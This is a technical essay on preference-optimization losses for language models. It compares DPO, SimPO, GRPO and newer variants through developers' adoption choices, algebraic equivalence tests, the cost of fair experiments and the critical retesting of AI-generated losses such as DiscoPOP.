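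Ai2's main change to DPO for Olmo 3 was in the data. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) describes an experiment on a model that solved 76.0% of a set of school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning it on responses from a model of about equal ability lowered its score to 70.3%. DPO on pairs of those responses and worse ones from a much weaker model raised it to 81.5%. Ai2 therefore included rejected responses from weak models in Olmo 3's data. Hugging Face had paired responses from a 32-billion-parameter model with ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model for SmolLM3, so the two developers used similar data with different losses.

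Other developers have kept DPO but moved it online. The 8-billion-parameter model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) was trained with reinforcement learning and then online DPO, its only preference method. The 70-billion-parameter model had offline DPO first. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes online DPO with a reward model that estimates the chance that one response beats the other. For example, if the chance is 55%, the loss stops widening the scaled margin at 0.20. This gives the same gradients as RPO with the coin-flip distance, so Phoenix-VL's developers adopted RPO's loss but called it online DPO.

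The spread of GRPO is only weak evidence that its formula works better than others, because developers usually adopted it together with newly generated responses and automatically checked answers. Lanchantin and colleagues found that switching from offline to online DPO generally helped more than replacing online DPO with GRPO.

### What is unknown about closed models

The developers of the leading closed models don't publish comparable detail. Outsiders don't know which preference losses these developers currently use, with what settings, or which alternatives they rejected. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini through a DPO service that OpenAI offers to customers. The service shows that OpenAI's software supports DPO, but not that OpenAI itself used DPO to train GPT-4.1 mini.

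Lambert suggests that DPO leads to a good model but not the best one, and that most labs have the engineers to use methods that can produce better models. These views are plausible, and Lambert has worked on Ai2's models, but the lecture presents them as hypotheses.

### What does adoption prove?

Adoption shows that a method works well enough to train a useful model at a size that few published studies reach. A loss that is unstable at 400 billion parameters would cost its developer a lot of money. Developers' reports are also good evidence about problems. Meta and NVIDIA used different data and very different betas, yet both added a fine-tuning term to counter likelihood displacement, the drop in the probability of preferred responses. The problem is therefore unlikely to be limited to small academic experiments.

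Adoption is much weaker evidence that the chosen loss is better than its rivals. Even Ai2, which compared losses experimentally before choosing one for Tülu 3, used an early checkpoint and a public dataset rather than its final data. The result may also not hold for another developer's training. Geng and Lambert report that one fine-tuned model can score below another before DPO and well above it afterward, so the ranking of losses might also depend on the earlier training stages.

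NVIDIA seems to have chosen GRPO for Llama-Nemotron Ultra's chat training because it was convenient. Its engineers had already built a GRPO system for the reasoning stage that could handle Ultra's size, so reusing it would have saved work. NVIDIA had just raised Super's Arena-Hard score by 19 points with online RPO, and it writes that it followed the same process for Ultra except for using GRPO. It gives no reason for the change and reports no comparison. Existing software may have influenced Hugging Face too. It maintains TRL, a training library that lets users switch between many preference losses with one line of code, so losses already in TRL were the easiest to test. Hugging Face skipped reinforcement learning for SmolLM3 mostly because it ran out of time.

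Settings can also become conventions. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) refers to length-normalized DPO as the OLMo setting and uses a beta of 5, the value Ai2 chose for Tülu 3 two years earlier. Lambert lists Liquid AI's LFM2 as another model trained with length-normalized DPO. If later developers copied Ai2's choice without testing alternatives, their models add little evidence that the choice was right.

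### Did academic attention predict use?

Academic attention was a poor guide to which complete losses developers would adopt. IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO appear in many academic comparisons, but none of the developers discussed here reports training a released model with any of them. APO-zero and BCO, which developers did use to train released models, appear in fewer. This is a small sample, and other developers may have chosen differently.

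Attention better predicted which ideas developers would borrow. Ai2 tested and rejected SimPO but kept length normalization, which SimPO had made popular. Ai2 traces the idea to the original DPO paper and credits Meng and colleagues with finding settings that made it work.

A successful model may do more than a paper to spread an objective among developers. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in early 2024, but according to Hugging Face, reinforcement learning caught on among open-model developers only after DeepSeek-R1 came out about a year later.

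## How should researchers decide which new methods deserve attention?

A researcher can reject many new losses without training a model. An afternoon of algebra usually shows whether a loss is an old one in new notation, while a fair experiment takes dozens of training runs, so it makes sense to run the quickest tests first and stop at the first decisive result.

| Test | Rough cost | Result that ends the inquiry |
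|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the loss in standard form | An hour | It is an earlier loss with a setting renamed |
| Solve for the best margin on one pair | An hour | The best margin favors the response that most annotators rejected |
| Compare gradients with those of known losses | An hour or two | On the same responses, they match a known loss's gradients up to a constant factor |
| Train a small model, with equal tuning and enough seeds | A few hundred dollars | The plausible range of gains includes nothing worth having |
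| Repeat with a larger model | $25 to $300 per run | The gain disappears |
| Measure behavior other than win rate | Evaluation only | The model has lost an ability its users need |

Gaikwad's recipe for the first test is to write the loss as a function of the gap between two scores, check that it meets Opal's conditions, and compare the result with known forms. Mistakes are easy to make by hand, as Opal's conclusion about SPPO shows, but a numerical check catches many of them. The check computes the published loss and the known loss it supposedly matches on a few dozen random sets of log probabilities, then tests whether one is always the same multiple of the other, plus a fixed constant.

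A new method may still deserve attention even if its loss has the same optimum as an existing loss on a single preference pair, because the two losses can have different gradients, as DPO and the exponential loss do.

### SimPO on paper

SimPO drops DPO's reference model, divides each log probability by the response's length, and adds a target margin $\gamma$. Its loss is $-\log\sigma(u-\gamma)$, where $u$ is now $\beta$ times the difference in log probability per token.

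Whether SimPO has a standard form depends on where $\gamma$ goes. Gaikwad's consistency check adds up the gaps for A over B, B over C and C over A, which should total zero. If $\gamma$ is part of the gap, the total is $-3\gamma$ and SimPO has no standard form. If $\gamma$ is part of the link function, SimPO passes the check, and its link is DPO's logistic curve shifted sideways.

To see what the shift does, suppose a fraction $p$ of annotators prefer A. The average loss is lowest when

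$$p\,\sigma(\gamma-u)=(1-p)\,\sigma(\gamma+u)$$

When $\gamma$ is 0, the solution is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, as in DPO. Meng and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 2 for one of their Llama 3 models.

| Annotators who prefer A | Best $u$ with $\gamma=0$ | Best $u$ with $\gamma=1$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.15 | 1.55 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 5.59 | 1.2 |

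Changing beta would multiply every best margin by the same number. The ratios at 60% and 80% are close, so when annotators disagree, using a target margin of 1 has almost the same effect as dividing beta by about 1.7. The match is worse for near-unanimous pairs, where the target margin adds about 1 to the best margin.

This calculation changes how to interpret the paper's test of whether the target margin matters. With a Mistral base model, Meng and colleagues used a beta of 2 and a target margin of 1.6. Setting the target margin to zero lowered the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score from 21.5% to 16.8%. But for a target margin of 1.6, the ratios at 60% and 80% are 2.7 and 2.0, so a fair comparison would also have lowered beta to between 0.7 and 1. The search for SimPO's settings covered only betas of 2 and 2.5. With the Mistral Instruct model, where the target margin was only 0.3, removing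 it lowered the score by 1.2 points, about one standard error for a score of this kind.

SimPO divides log probability by length, and no constant can reproduce that in DPO. With beta at 2, a target margin of 1 and 80% agreement, SimPO's best gap is 1.08 per token. The difference in total log probability is then 43 for two 40-token responses and 431 for two 400-token responses. DPO's best margin is $1.39/\beta$ at any length. Leaving aside the reference model, DPO would need a beta of 0.032 to match SimPO on the short pair and 0.0032 on the long one. If the two responses in a pair have different lengths, even a separate beta for each pair would not be enough.

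The gradients differ in the same way. In the running example, after training has widened the gap, SimPO (with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$) raises the 50-token summary's log probability with a strength of 0.019 and lowers the 40-token summary's with a strength of 0.024, while DPO uses 0.038 for both. If the summaries were ten times as long with the same log probabilities per token, SimPO's two strengths would be a tenth as large.

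After three tests that need no GPU, the length division and the missing reference model deserve an experiment, and the target margin mostly doesn't. Meng and colleagues also found that removing the length division lowered the score far more than removing the target margin did, from 21.5% to 11.9% with the base model and from 32.1% to 19.1% with the Instruct model. However, removing the division also multiplies the objective's score for each response by the response's length, so unless beta shrank to match, the experiment changed both the length normalization and the scale of those scores.

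### A newer loss on paper

ξ-DPO, which Fan and colleagues published in 2026 as an easier-to-tune successor to SimPO, shows how the same tests can separate the parts of a new loss. Its derivation replaces SimPO's logistic curve with a squared one and calls this an "equivalent transformation". The one-pair test shows otherwise. With a target of 1 and 80% agreement, the best scaled margin is 0.6 for the squared loss and 2.15 for SimPO.

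Fan and colleagues then nearly switch off the loss for pairs that have passed the target, which makes the loss curve very close to the truncated squared loss that Tang and colleagues tried in 2024. A Llama 3 model scored 57.5% on AlpacaEval 2 with this change but only 21.7% without it, which was below its starting score of 24.0%.

The new part of ξ-DPO is its target. The method divides the per-token gap by the sum of the absolute values of the two responses' per-token log probabilities, so it requires a wider gap when the responses are less predictable. With a target of 0.35, the trained policy's two summaries in the running example would need a gap of 0.67 per token. Two highly predictable responses, with log probabilities of $-0.1$ and $-0.2$ per token, would need a gap of only about 0.1. No single setting of SimPO can vary the required gap in this way, so ξ-DPO is worth a training experiment.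 Its reported leads over SimPO on AlpacaEval 2, between 1.9 and 3.3 points across four setups, are small enough that researchers should next check them with repeated seeds.

### What a fair experiment costs

At $3 per GPU-hour, Li's roughly 240 training runs cost about $705, or $3 per run. The number of runs that a comparison needs depends on how much scores vary between seeds and how small a gain is worth finding. If scores have a standard deviation of $s$ and the gain is $\delta$, a single planned comparison with the usual 5% threshold has an 80% chance of detecting the gain when each loss gets about

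$$n\approx 16\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

seeds. Losses in Li's main experiment typically had a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

| Gain to detect | Seeds per loss | Runs for two losses | Cost at $3 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 6 | 12 | $36 |
| 2 points | 20 | 40 | $120 |
| 1 point | 77 | 154 | $462 |

Tuning both losses, with nine settings each and three seeds per setting, adds 54 runs, or about $160, which brings the total cost of a fair test for a 2-point gain to around $280. The final comparison should use new seeds, because the best setting's score in the search was probably due partly to luck.

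Equal tuning requires sensible ranges as well as equal numbers of settings. Meng and colleagues tried 12 combinations of beta and target margin for SimPO but only three betas for DPO, each with four learning rates. The extra attempts probably don't explain SimPO's lead, because R-DPO also had 12 combinations and scored from 0.6 points below DPO to 2.3 points above it. The range may have mattered more, because the lowest beta Meng and colleagues tried for DPO was 0.01, and Gorbatovski and colleagues later got their best result with an 8-billion-parameter model at 0.003.

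Larger models cost more to train, but how much more depends on the data and the setup. Meng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs in 60 minutes with SimPO and 73 minutes with DPO, which would cost about $24 and $29 at Li's price. Mahadik and colleagues needed 105 GPU-hours to train a model of the same size with DPO, which would cost $315. If results vary between seeds as much for larger models as they did for Li's small ones, comparing two losses with 20 seeds each would cost about $1,100 based on Meng and colleagues' runs and $12,600 based on Mahadik and colleagues' run.

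The small experiment can also give the wrong answer about large models. Li advises researchers to test at the size they intend to deploy, and Mahadik and colleagues found that the best DPO settings for small models tended to be poor for large ones. A failed test at 1.5 billion parameters is therefore a good reason to drop a loss for small models but a weaker one for large models. Anyone who cares only about 8-billion-parameter models and has the compute to test them should skip the small experiment.

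Li's other advice is harder to follow because it recommends plain DPO but also prefers SimPO for models of 7 billion parameters or more trained with LoRA. The SimPO recommendation rests on a fragile 2-point lead at that size, so plain DPO is the safer default.

### Beyond the win rate

Win rates can hide large differences between losses. Meng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with nine losses and also tested its school mathematics. Four of the losses include a fine-tuning term that raises the probability of the preferred response. (CPO here is the older method of that name, contrastive preference optimization, and RRHF is a ranking loss from 2023.)

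| Loss | Fine-tuning term | AlpacaEval 2 | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 26.0 | 68.7 |
| CPO | yes | 28.9 | 67.4 |
| SLiC-HF | yes | 26.9 | 66.6 |
| RRHF | yes | 31.3 | 66.1 |
| ORPO | yes | 28.5 | 64.6 |
| IPO | no | 35.6 | 58.2 |
| KTO | no | 33.1 | 57.0 |
| SimPO | no | 44.7 | 50.7 |
| DPO | no | 40.3 | 49.8 |
| R-DPO | no | 41.1 | 43.9 |

All four losses with the term kept most of the model's mathematical ability, and all four had lower win rates than the other five. A company building a mathematics tutor would do better with ORPO than with SimPO, although SimPO scores 16 points higher on AlpacaEval 2. Comparing only SimPO and DPO would not have revealed this tradeoff, because both lost about 18 points in mathematics.

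The fine-tuning term may keep the model closer to its starting point, so it both gains and loses less. On mathematics, the same split appeared with the Llama 3 base model but not with the two Mistral models. Meng and colleagues also mention that the test may have used a different chat format from the training data, which could account for part of the drop in scores. Even so, an 18-point drop is too large to ignore when choosing a loss function.

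### Is work on new losses wasted?

Li thinks researchers should put less effort into new losses. Li estimates that model size moves scores by about 50 points, the type of training by 10, the choice between online and offline training by 9, and the loss by 1. Li compares the field to research on GANs, where people kept inventing losses while better data and evaluation produced the real gains.

The figure for model size isn't a useful comparison. Li's 7-billion-parameter model solved 75.8% of the test problems before any further training, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 31.2%, so most of the effect of size came from pretraining done by others. A graduate student can't choose to work on a larger model instead of a new loss, but could work on preference data or on how often to refresh the training responses. Li is probably right about these two, since controlled experiments have found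 larger effects from both than from switching between well-tuned pairwise losses.

A method that duplicates an existing one mostly wastes researchers' attention, since the computing for a small test costs a few hundred dollars. If 300 people each spend an hour on a paper about a loss that turns out to be DPO with a different beta, together they have spent more than seven weeks of full-time work. Reviewers are short of time too. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that submissions to the machine learning conference NeurIPS grew about tenfold in less than a decade, to over 27,000 in 2025, while the number of qualified reviewers grew much more slowly.

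On the other hand, new losses make unifying theories possible. Nobody could have built the families of Tang, Sun and their colleagues when DPO was the only example. But this argument gets weaker with each new loss. Three known losses were enough for Tang and colleagues, and it is hard to see what a fortieth logistic loss with a new offset would add.

A better argument for continuing is that a small change can provide a new guarantee. Chi-squared preference optimization adds one term to DPO and provably handles gaps in the data better. Gaikwad's criterion would not count this as "substantive algorithmic novelty", because it requires a new method to break at least one of Opal's three conditions. Apart from its clipping, this loss has one score per response, equal weights and a logistic link, so it meets all three.

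A paper's claims are a better guide to whether its method deserves attention than how much of the objective's formula it changes. A reader can check a claimed guarantee by reading the proof and asking whether its assumptions hold. If a paper claims only a higher win rate, most readers can wait until someone else has retested it.

### Who publishes the retests?

Waiting for a retest works only if somebody does one, and researchers get little credit for that. Schaeffer and colleagues propose that the large machine learning conferences add a "Refutations and Critiques" track, with the same peer review and prestige as their other tracks. Researchers could criticize other people's papers or their own, and those whose papers were criticized could take part in the review. The track would probably begin as a pilot. NeurIPS, one of these conferences, published the proposal in its 2025 position paper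 track.

The proposed track would also accept critiques of results that are reproducible but misleading. For preference losses, these critiques are more important than checks for errors, because a new loss can beat an untuned DPO baseline every time someone repeats the experiment.

Schaeffer and colleagues describe one such case, in which a 2024 paper reported that a new optimizer beat a standard one. Another researcher found that the standard optimizer had been poorly tuned. The researcher posted this on Twitter but never wrote a paper, saying that the research community would not value one. In a second case, closer to preference training, an influential OpenAI paper on learning to summarize gave a supposedly exact formula for the KL divergence that results from picking the best of several responses. Other researchers later proved that the formula gives only a loose upper bound. Schaeffer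 and colleagues know of no attempt to check how the error affected the studies that relied on the formula.

Published critiques can also go unnoticed. One critique in the online journal *Distill* has 2% as many citations as the well-known paper on adversarial examples that it criticizes.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that much of their evidence is anecdotal. A track for refutations would also need safeguards against weak ones. Li's experiment could not reliably detect a gain of 4 points, so a paper that used it to "refute" ORPO would be as misleading as one that oversold ORPO. Reviewers could address this by asking researchers to report the smallest difference each retest was likely to detect.

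A careful retest could also reach a conference audience through a journal. The journal track that NeurIPS (2026) announced for this year's conference features 88 papers from three journals that accept work all year round, though the track is not specifically for critiques.

### Losses written by AI

AI models can now supply new losses faster than anyone can test them. In an early demonstration, Lu, Holt and colleagues (2024, *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*) gave GPT-4 the code and scores of several known losses and asked it to write a new one. They checked that the code ran, trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with the new loss, and gave GPT-4 the model's MT-Bench score before asking for the next loss. They tested about 100 losses this way. Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024, *Learning Loss Landscapes in Preference Optimization*)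 instead used an evolutionary algorithm to search for losses for difficult cases, such as data of mixed quality.

Lu and colleagues list seven losses as the best, and all seven blend or reweight the logistic, exponential and hinge curves. Comparing gradients makes some of them easy to recognize. For example, PADLL has the same gradient as DPO up to a constant factor, except that pairs with a negative margin count half as much.

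Lu and colleagues recommend a loss they named DiscoPOP, which shifts from the logistic curve to the exponential one as the scaled margin $u$ grows:

$$f(u)=(1-w)\log(1+e^{-u})+w\,e^{-u},\qquad w=\sigma(u/0.05)$$

The slope of this formula is $+0.78$ at $u=0$, where training starts, so the loss rises as the margin widens, and the first update pushes the policy toward the rejected responses. The loss has a local minimum at $u=-0.12$ and a local maximum at $u=0.07$, and it falls steadily only beyond the maximum. With beta at 0.05, the value used in the search, the maximum is at a margin of about 1.4, low enough that updates from other pairs could move a pair past it. With beta at 0.01, the maximum is at a margin of about 7 and the minimum is at about $-12$.

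In one experiment, Lu and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews. With beta at 0.01, the model got stuck writing mostly negative ones, and they suspect it was caught in the dip. They suggest the odd shape might also help training, but they don't test this.

DiscoPOP's reported gain over DPO is also doubtful. DiscoPOP scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length, compared with 12.8% for the researchers' own DPO model. But an official DPO model from Hugging Face, trained with the recipe they were following, scored 14.7%.

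The more losses researchers test, the more likely one is to score well by luck. If runs vary as much as Li measured for DPO, the best of 100 losses that are no better than DPO would appear to beat it by about 5.8 points, compared with 3.5 for the best of ten. For example, DBAQL had the highest MT-Bench score in Lu and colleagues' search, which was guided by MT-Bench. But on AlpacaEval 2, DBAQL won 54.4% of comparisons with the fine-tuned starting model, the lowest rate of all 11 models tested, while DPO won 63.3%.

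Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, and writing a plausible loss function now takes almost no effort. Writing the paper is easier too. In *AI-Native Academia @ NeurIPS 2026*, a call for workshop papers, Wang (2026) describes authors who draft with language models, reviewers who summarize with them, and program chairs who use them to sort submissions. Program chairs from five conferences are scheduled to discuss how to redesign these venues on a panel at the workshop in December 2026.

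A training run costs the same whoever wrote the loss. At $25 per run, training one 8-billion-parameter model with each of 100 losses costs $2,500. Trying nine settings for each loss, then doing another 20 runs with different seeds, would cost about $72,500. Researchers can shorten the list with tests that need no training, and a program can do much of the work. It can compute each loss's slope at zero, find the best margin at several levels of agreement, and compare the gradients with those of every known loss. For DiscoPOP, computing the slope at zero takes one line of calculus.
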